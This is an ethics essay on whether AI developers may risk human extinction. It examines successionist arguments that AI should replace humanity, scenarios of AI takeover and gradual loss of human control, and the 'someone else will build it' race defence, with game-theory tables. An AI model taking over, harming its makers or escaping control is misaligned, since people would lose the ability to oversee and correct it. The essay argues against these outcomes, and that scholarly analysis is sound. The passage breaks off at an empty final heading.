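There are good reasons to doubt that AI would prevent every death. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the AI professor Emma Pierson writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer and recently had her ovaries removed. She still hopes AI development will slow down. She expects AI to help with cancer but thinks a cure depends on experiments and clinical trials that can't run at the speed of a computer. AI's rapid progress in mathematics doesn't refute her,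 because proofs can be checked without clinical trials. The founder of a biotechnology company similarly argues in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will get stuck on questions that need data "we can't scale". Ageing may be the hardest case. According to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, researchers would have to follow large numbers of patients for decades to show that a treatment reduces deaths from it.

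Slow trials don't by themselves reduce the number of deaths a delay could cause, however. If cures would arrive 20 years after superintelligence, postponing superintelligence by a year could still postpone the cures by a year, and just as many people might die waiting. A delay would cause fewer deaths if other necessary work continued in the meantime, such as collecting data, training doctors and improving regulation. Andreessen's recent comments suggest that this work matters a great deal. The summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) reports his view that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change". In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. If so, a country could remove those barriers during a one-year pause and delay the cures by much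 less than a year.

Governments could also pause only the most powerful general models and leave medical tools alone. Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine, and Pierson thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the tools they have. Barnett answers that medicine advances with the whole economy. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He therefore thinks only general AI could speed up medicine enough. But his example suggests that cures could take a long time to arrive even after a superintelligence had worked out what they required.

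Counting years of life instead of lives usually makes delay look better, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI could give each of them 15 more years, a year's delay would lose 930 million years of life. Extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years in total. Delay no longer looks better on this count if AI also stops ageing, because the old then have as many years to lose as the young. Counting prosperity can raise the cut in risk needed to justify delay. If AI made every year of life twice as good without making lives longer, each person would lose the equivalent of one ordinary year from a year's delay and 80 from extinction, so delay would have to cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points.

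Counting future people changes the calculation most. At about 130 million births a year, another thousand years of humanity would mean 130 billion more people. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold far more than 10<sup>23</sup> lives. Even at 10<sup>23</sup>, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one part in a thousand trillion. Barnett rejects such sums because they make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. He adds that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so nobody can know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. This is a good reason to distrust the largest numbers, but we don't need a long forecast to know that extinction would prevent the next generation from being born. Barnett also argues that extinction by AI might not leave the future empty, because the systems that replaced us could build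 a civilisation of their own.

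## Whether AI successors could make up for human extinction

Human extinction would kill eight billion people, but many philosophers think the worst part would be losing everything that would have come later. Matthew Barnett suggests that the AI systems that replaced us might build a civilisation of their own. If that civilisation thrived, it might make up for some of that loss.

### What extinction adds to eight billion deaths

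In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the smaller war. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the larger one only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the smaller one could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so a war that killed everyone could prevent almost all of human history.

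In 2025 Émile Torres sorted views about extinction into three groups by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks the process would be bad if it made people suffer or die early. On *equivalence views*, nothing else about extinction is bad. On *further-loss views*, extinction is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as happiness, art, science and projects that take many generations. On *pro-extinctionist views*, a world without humans would be better than one with them, usually because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Most people who hold pro-extinctionist views still oppose killing anyone.

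Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. The three groups judge this very differently from a massacre. The last column of the table follows from Torres's classification but isn't part of it.

| View | Superintelligence kills everyone | Superintelligence persuades everyone not to have children | Could AI successors make up for it? |
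|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad | No, because they do nothing for the people who died |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and the loss afterwards may be worse than the deaths | Very bad | Partly, if they preserve what would otherwise be missing |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world is better afterwards | Good | There is no later loss to make up for, and successors who suffered would make things worse |

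Torres mostly holds an equivalence view. Only someone with a further-loss view can say that successors would compensate for anything.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) examines how quickly we should settle space on the impersonal view, which also counts lives that exist only because of our choices. By his most conservative estimate, every second's delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction loses the same amount on average. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, it has to lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage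 points, or 7.6 million times as much. Bostrom's 2026 case for building superintelligence soon depends on the person-affecting view.

But the waste Bostrom feared was the loss of intelligent life that began on Earth, and a superintelligence would also be such life. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, writes that researchers at Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", which threatens all such life, from "hx-risk", which threatens only humans. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of similar moral status, even non-biological ones. So people who agree that we must prevent human extinction can disagree about whether an AI takeover would count as extinction.

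Barnett uses this gap to argue that *Astronomical Waste* gives little support for delaying AI. An asteroid might end all intelligent life on Earth, whereas an AI that killed us would still exist afterwards. He says everyone's death would be a devastating tragedy, but not on the astronomical scale that Bostrom's argument requires.

### Inevitable, permissible or good

Successionists often move between three different claims: that AI will replace us whatever we do, that it would be permissible to let it, and that the result would be good. Richard Sutton, who won computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, defended inevitability in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

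1. No government or shared outlook controls the whole world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI or humans augmented with AI will succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but replied that they allow for bad futures as well as good ones. A critic could also reject Sutton's assumption that a divided world can't hold a technology back. Every country has joined the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even without a world government. And even if the most intelligent beings do gain power, they need not kill everyone else, just as humans became dominant without wiping out chimpanzees.

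Inevitability also has no bearing on whether we should welcome AI. Sutton argues in *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract of a talk he gave in February, that we can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and should therefore greet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But a doctor may know that a patient will die within the year, and this doesn't give her a reason to be proud of his death or a right to hasten it.

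Sutton's case for permissibility rests on comparing AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reprints parts of a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked how he would feel if AIs decided to wipe us out, Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought extinction would be OK if we were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

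But Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Hardly anyone would volunteer to die to make way for AI, so a violent succession would be wrong by this standard. The comparison with children doesn't support one either. Even if AIs are like children and we may not switch them off, grown children may not kill their parents, and the police can stop them from trying. If a couple knew that their next child had a one in ten chance of killing the whole town, the child's right to freedom would not be a reason to conceive it.

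Larry Page's views are known only secondhand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls hearing him tell Elon Musk that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. One listener's memory of a private argument is much weaker evidence of Page's views than Sutton's own lectures and interviews are of his. Tegmark's account also doesn't establish whether Page would have accepted a future in which digital minds killed everyone, or only one in which they surpassed us.

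Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, appeals to physics. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* proposes following the "will of the universe", meaning a thermodynamic tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. It describes Verdon and some other members as "post-humanists", on the grounds that consciousness can spread to the stars only in non-biological form. AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counter-productive for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. But even if matter does tend to organise itself in this way, that tendency isn't a will, and it doesn't follow that we should promote it, since tumours also capture energy and use it to grow.

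### The argument that replacement would be good

A better argument appeals to wellbeing:

1. Wellbeing is equally valuable whoever has it and whatever their body is made of.
2. AIs could have far more wellbeing than humans, because the same resources could support more of them, and each could be happier.
3. So a future full of AIs could be far better than a human one.
4. We ought to bring about the best future we can, even if there are no humans in it.

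It is hard to deny the premise that wellbeing counts equally whoever has it. If aliens could feel pain as we do, torturing them would be as bad as torturing us, even though they would share none of our DNA. People once thought that someone's race affected how much their wellbeing counted, and we now think they were wrong. The successionist argument is weaker if it rests on the value of intelligence instead of wellbeing, as Verdon's seems to. We don't think a clever person's life is worth more than anyone else's, and a machine that felt nothing would gain nothing from existing, however intelligent it was.

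The premise about quantity goes back to Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from everything than we do that utilitarians would have to give it all we have. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have since argued that digital minds might be like that, and they call such minds "super-beneficiaries".

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that we may let people die to make room. Suppose a family of eight would enjoy a house twice as much as the family of four who live there. The eight may not kill the four and move in, because their happiness would not compensate the dead. Utilitarians usually explain this by saying that a society that allowed such killings would live in fear. That explanation fails for a sudden extinction, which would leave nobody to be afraid. Utilitarians therefore have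 to accept the killing in principle or find another reason to reject it.

One reason is that replacement would be unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to super-beneficiaries (AIs that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans do) and leaving humans 0.01%. If the AIs' wellbeing rises in proportion to what they own, sparing humans would reduce it by only one part in ten thousand. With the resources of many galaxies to share, humans could still be richer than they are today. Hendrycks objects that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that utilitarians who had to choose would choose the AIs. He may be right about what utilitarians would choose if forced, but developers don't face that choice now, because they could wait until they knew how to make humans and AIs live together.

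The argument also assumes that the successors would feel something. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists consciousness, existing as separate individuals, and an interest in art and philosophy as traits that would make AIs acceptable heirs. An AI with almost any goal would find physics useful, but one that only wanted to make paperclips might have no use for music. Consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them. A chatbot's talk about its feelings is weak evidence that it has any, because it learned to talk from people who do. If the successors felt nothing, they might fill space with machinery and no one would be there to enjoy it.

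Even conscious successors might be miserable, or might pursue a goal that has nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing. An AI that killed its makers because they had failed to control its goals would be unlikely to protect anyone's happiness. A successionist who cares about wellbeing therefore has to solve much of the alignment problem too, and Bostrom's arithmetic applies again. If the future could last a billion years, even a ten-million-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a flourishing civilisation of AIs by more than one percentage point. Some utilitarians worry that humans might use the delay to keep AIs subordinate for ever. That is a good reason for them to oppose a permanent ban, but it doesn't justify racing to build advanced AI.

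Some people reject the argument because they care about their own kind. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets, even if they spread more slowly and enjoy less total wellbeing. This need not be a prejudice. A father who saves his daughter from a fire before two strangers isn't claiming that her life is objectively worth more than theirs. People can use loyalty to excuse racism, but someone can want humanity to continue and still think it wrong to make a machine suffer.

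Finally, even a sound argument that AI successors could make up for human extinction would not give any developer the right to act on it. People disagree deeply about whether wellbeing is all that matters and whether machines could have any. A developer who risked everyone's life on one answer would be imposing a disputed philosophy on eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of it.

### How many people in AI accept extinction

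The only estimates of how many AI developers accept human extinction come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch wrote in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seem to feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. According to an AI Frontiers essay, he also estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think we should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. The essay doesn't explain how he reached these figures. If the two groups don't overlap, they add up to 15%, which is more than his earlier maximum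 of 10%.

Critch hasn't done a survey, and people may say things over dinner to provoke an argument, though others may hide their views. Michael Druggan posted opinions of this kind while working at Musk's company xAI, then announced that he no longer worked there because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that such sentiments are common when AI researchers socialise. According to the extracts on Slashdot, he thinks few people truly believe them, but those few are in very influential positions.

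Hendrycks made a broader charge in September 2026, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity even if none of them wants it to go extinct. He imagines a case in which voters decide to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness might then release systems that could take over, and accept the risk of extinction. He considers utilitarians a greater threat than accelerationists because their ideas sound kind and, he believes, are more common among the industry's leaders. He says the American public should see their influence as a severe insider threat, and that it may make sense for the government to block that influence once AI research is more fully automated.

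Hendrycks's evidence that such people run AI companies is mostly about whom they know. He notes that several leading figures at Anthropic have shared a home with, or been married to, founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. This shows that they know the arguments, but not that they would release a dangerous AI because of them. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them endorses extinction. Dario Amodei, whom he names, signed the 2023 statement that said preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

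The post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommended the essay to effective altruists, and several replied. One wrote that the movement worries about human extinction almost obsessively. Another said that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs may have no wellbeing or may suffer. The second reply is correct, but it makes human survival depend on an estimate of how machines feel, which is what alarms Hendrycks.

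Readers also objected to his alternative, "Eigenism", which weighs each person's wellbeing by how closely connected we are to them. One reader said that a table in the paper proposing the theory gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If so, the theory has shocking implications of its own. But most people who want humanity to survive don't need such a precise theory, just as they don't need one to know that they shouldn't kill their neighbours.

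### Handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. That question is separate from whether it would be acceptable for humanity to die out. A patient can let a surgeon make every decision during an operation because he wants to live. Similarly, someone might want AI to run hospitals, courts or even governments because she thinks more people would flourish.

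The AI Frontiers essay tends to blur the two. It cites arguments about AI control, neither of which depends on anyone dying. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective" AIs because they are more likely than we are to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. The essay acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

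The two questions are still connected, because people who had given up control might be unable to take it back. Critch thought this was the more likely route to extinction. In 2024 he put the total chance that AI would lead to our extinction at 85%, with 35% from losing control of one of the first systems to match human intelligence and a further 50% from a gradual process afterwards. In that process, companies automate mining, manufacturing, construction and transport until machines can sustain an economy without us. Farming, medicine and other industries that serve only people then decline, while pollution, shortages or war kill those who remain. Critch expects that between 1% and 10% of people would willingly tolerate this and would grow more powerful as it went on.

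Not everyone who would hand power to AI believes that it deserves to inherit the Earth. Critch lists several motives, including love for an AI companion, anger at what humans have done and greed. He compares the greedy to tobacco companies, which don't want their customers to fall ill but sell cigarettes anyway. Someone who hands over power for money and doesn't care what follows is reckless. If she sincerely believes that handing it over will make people safer, she may be mistaken or negligent, but that doesn't make her a successionist.

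### When extinction is part of the hoped-for outcome

A developer who hopes AI will kill everyone so that better minds can take our place intends those deaths under Duff's test, since his plan would fail if people survived. In law, recklessness requires a substantial risk, but a person who acts on purpose can be guilty even when the harm is unlikely. A man who posts poisoned chocolates to his enemy has attempted murder even if he knows that most parcels to that address go missing.

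As with the nephew's poison, having a worse aim doesn't necessarily make an act more wrong. If a successionist estimates that his system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. If a reluctant developer puts her own system's risk at 10%, the expected toll is 800 million, a thousand times higher.

The successionist also can't use the best justification available to a developer who wants humanity to survive, which is that the people she endangers may gain longer and healthier lives. He hopes those people will die, so he can't offer them anything. On the person-affecting view, his successors' happiness doesn't count as a benefit either, because they would exist only as a result of his choice. Accelerationists therefore can't answer the same objection by promising both cures and worthy heirs, because the case for cures assumes that our deaths are the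 disaster to avoid, while the case for heirs assumes that they are acceptable.

Someone who hopes for extinction has a reason to sabotage precautions, so his colleagues would be right to keep him away from the work, however small they think the risk is. But this justifies excluding people for what they are prepared to do, not for merely holding similar beliefs. A rule that excluded all utilitarians, as Hendrycks's proposal might, would also exclude people who spend their careers trying to prevent extinction.

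A successionist might argue that he acts out of compassion for billions of future minds. On Rosen and Zimmerman's view, sincere moral error could excuse even him. But unlike a greedy developer, who doesn't mind humanity surviving, he hopes to replace people and goes ahead knowing that almost all of them would object.

Much less of this applies to a successionist who wants humanity to end only by consent. If everyone freely chose to have no children and left the world to AI, this would not kill anyone or override anyone's wishes. Someone with a further-loss view might still think it a terrible waste. But a person who argues for that future in a lecture, as Sutton does, is not gambling with other people's lives if they don't help build anything that could force it on anyone.

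## Whether a race with other developers justifies or excuses taking part

Developers who admit that the risk is high most often defend themselves by pointing at each other. Written out as an argument, the defence is:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. The extinction risk is lower if we take part than if we leave the work to others.
3. We would stop if the others did.
4. Therefore we may take part.

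The promise to stop matters because if a company would continue even after every rival quit, its rivals are not the reason it continues.

This defence has an advantage over the promise of cures. Suppose the risk is 12% if a careful company stays out and 10% if it takes part. Taking part then makes everyone safer, including the farmer in Niger who will never buy the company's products, and it's hard to see what complaint he could have. The defence's premises must be true, but the company doesn't need to claim that superintelligence would be good.

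### "If I don't, someone else will"

In a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

Glover distinguished this from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, none of them makes any villager noticeably hungrier, but together they take all the food. Glover held each bandit responsible for his share of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. A leading AI company can't claim that its contribution is tiny in any case. Anthropic raised more than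 $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The weapons scientist's argument is harder to answer. Some people would tell him to refuse whatever happens, in the spirit of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was unconvinced, though he warned that people who say they make no difference often overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. Bernard Williams had described a similar case in 1973, in which a chemist called George knows that if he turns down a weapons job, it will go to a man who is keener on the weapons and would work faster. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should take the job, because people can't treat their deepest commitments as items in a calculation. But if George refused while believing that this would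 make everyone on Earth more likely to die, he would be giving very great weight to his own integrity. So I don't think we can reject the AI developers' version of the argument on principle, without looking at the facts.

The claim that someone will build superintelligence "whatever we do" is plausible if "we" means one company, because the other leading developers would continue if it closed. It is much less plausible if "we" means all of them. Researchers have sometimes held back from what was possible, despite Sam Altman's 2019 remark, quoted by Häggström, that "technology happens because it is possible". In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Their colleagues complied until a conference agreed on safety rules the following year. Those biologists had far less money at stake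 than AI developers do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

People who believed this premise have also helped make it true. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company became one of the "others" that later founders cited. If someone starts a more careful company today, another founder will probably use it as an argument for starting one more.

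Even if superintelligence is bound to arrive, its date isn't fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If so, a company that brings the date forward does harm even if someone else would eventually have built the same thing.

### But China

American developers often say that if they slow down, China will win. Amodei writes that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Häggström answers that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. That is surely right, but it addresses only part of the worry. A Chinese company could cause extinction by accident, as an American one could, and a government that controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else.

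The danger of an accident is a reason for the United States and China to agree on limits, since an accident in either country would kill people in both. Fear of domination is a better reason to want to stay ahead, but anyone who gives it has to say how much extinction risk they would accept to avoid being dominated. Arthur Compton reportedly set the limit at about three in a million when the threat was Hitler. Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction could accept a much higher risk, but a Chinese engineer who fears American domination can make the same argument.

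Amodei wants democracies to slow down together rather than have America race as fast as it can. He also wants them to keep restricting exports to China and to seek a safety agreement with it. In November he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a treaty, but it counts against the view that the two countries can't cooperate at all.

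### Whether a careful company lowers the risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he helped found Anthropic because he believed it could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. He describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

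There is some evidence that a developer taking part in the race can influence how others handle safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish something similar.

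But Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Suppose the extinction risk would be 12% without Anthropic, and its research and example cut this by a quarter, to 9%. If competition from Anthropic also brings superintelligence forward by a year, and the lost year of safety work raises the risk by a third, the risk is back at 12%, no lower than it would be without Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect, and the people who know most about them work for the companies.

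In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the list and Amodei's reply. Calvin's examples included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei answered that some of these were ordinary business and that others, including the bill, could have been handled better. His own list included backing California's AI safety law, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

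Such sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic makes the world safer, because a company could give up billions for safety and still do more harm than good by speeding up its rivals.

Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei himself says in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. If so, a company could stay a little behind the frontier, keep some of its influence and do less to hurry everyone else. Someone who claims to be reducing the risk needs to explain why that wouldn't be safer.

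### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

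In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added in its announcement that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest standards alone. It cited a finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise and quietly defined the standards to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

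Giving up the promise openly was more honest than pretending to keep it. But Anthropic gave it up before anything had tested it, since the company also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a pause would make the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". And if Anthropic's example leads other companies to raise their safety standards as strongly as Amodei believes, they may also lower them when Anthropic does.

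Critics took this as proof that the company had changed. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Amodei says that in California Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.

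*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic was still trying to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". It also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Those researchers could be right even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, because the company leading the race is the most likely to build the first superintelligence.

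The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, but they disagree about the danger. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, wants AI to advance faster. Their signatures show that people with very different outlooks distrust Anthropic, but they don't show that the world would be safer without it.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky object more directly to the idea of a careful builder. They argue in their book that any superintelligence made with methods like today's would kill everyone, whoever made it, so on their view a company's care hardly matters. Amodei rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because he thinks developers' choices determine how large the risk is. He is probably right about today's models, but it is less clear what care would achieve with a superintelligence, since Evan Hubinger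 says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning one.

Yet even if adding a careful builder to a field of careless ones lowered the risk only from 99% to 98%, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show that taking part makes it harder to stop everyone, not just that the risk would remain terrible. Amodei's conduct gives them some support, since he has used the platform Anthropic gave him to argue against a general pause.

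### Whether they would stop if others did

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but weren't demanding an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported them in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

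The signatories said that competitive pressure was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Other races have different incentives. The table gives invented figures for two companies, A and B, first if each cares only about its own profit, then if both care only about avoiding extinction.

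| What the companies do | Profit to A and B, in billions (prisoner's dilemma) | Extinction risk (assurance game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | $3 and $3 | 2% |
| A slows down, B races | $0 and $5 | 12% |
| A races, B slows down | $5 and $0 | 12% |
| Both race | $1 and $1 | 10% |

If A cares only about profit, it should race no matter what B does, because it earns $5 billion instead of $3 billion if B slows down, and $1 billion instead of nothing if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each earns $1 billion, when each would have earned $3 billion if both had slowed down.

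If the companies care only about survival, A should still race when B races, because a 10% risk of extinction is better than a 12% risk, but A should slow down when B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side would cooperate if it could be sure that the other would. A company that promises to stop if others do implies that it is in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by breaking that promise.

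Some of the companies' actions fit the claim. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate worldwide. Players in an assurance game need such evaluators, because they let each company check that its rivals are keeping their word. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for other companies. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that other major developers backed Amodei's call.

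But Amodei has promised less than the defence requires. In November he proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and the speed of development, and repeated that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is a different condition from its rivals stopping. One of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable is that AI has great benefits, and that reason would still apply if every rival stopped. So he seems to be promising to slow down with the others, not to stop with them. For a developer who thinks this way, the race can justify only building faster than she otherwise would. She would build superintelligence even without rivals, so she has to justify building it by its benefits, and that argument raises the difficulties about consent.

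In its February policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has a clear lead, it will delay for as long as the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case developers usually describe.

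The Manhattan Project gives another reason to be wary of promises to stop. Many of its physicists joined because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. Almost everyone else stayed. By then they wanted to win the war with Japan, and they badly wanted to solve the problem of building the bomb.

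### Good reasons that add up to a wrong

In the assurance game, a company that races because its rival is racing has made no mistake. It has lowered the risk from 12% to 10%, which saves 160 million lives in expectation, and the same is true of its rival. But together they have left the risk at 10% when it could have been 2%, a difference of 640 million expected deaths.

Derek Parfit discussed a simpler case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. To avoid blaming uninvolved people, he defined those who together do the harm as the smallest group who could have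 prevented it by all acting differently.

If the leading AI companies could prevent extinction by all stopping, then on Parfit's account they would together be wrong to race, and none could excuse itself by saying that the others would have raced anyway. Anthropic's policy allows for a similar argument about "marginal risk", that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Every developer could truthfully say this while the total risk remained intolerable. To its credit, Anthropic says it will admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and that its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument.

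A developer can object that Parfit's gunmen make no difference to the outcome, while she improves it. One of the gunmen might likewise have joined in only because he was the better shot and wanted to spare the victim a slow death. That is a real defence if he couldn't have stopped the other man, but we would want to know whether he tried. Donald Regan argued in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that, besides doing what is best given how others behave, each person should be ready to join whoever else is willing to cooperate and do their part in the best plan open to them together. For an AI company, that means looking for willing partners, letting them inspect its work and supporting laws that would bind it as well as its rivals. A company that does these things has a much better claim to be racing reluctantly than one that only regrets the race.

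### Whether they had a real choice

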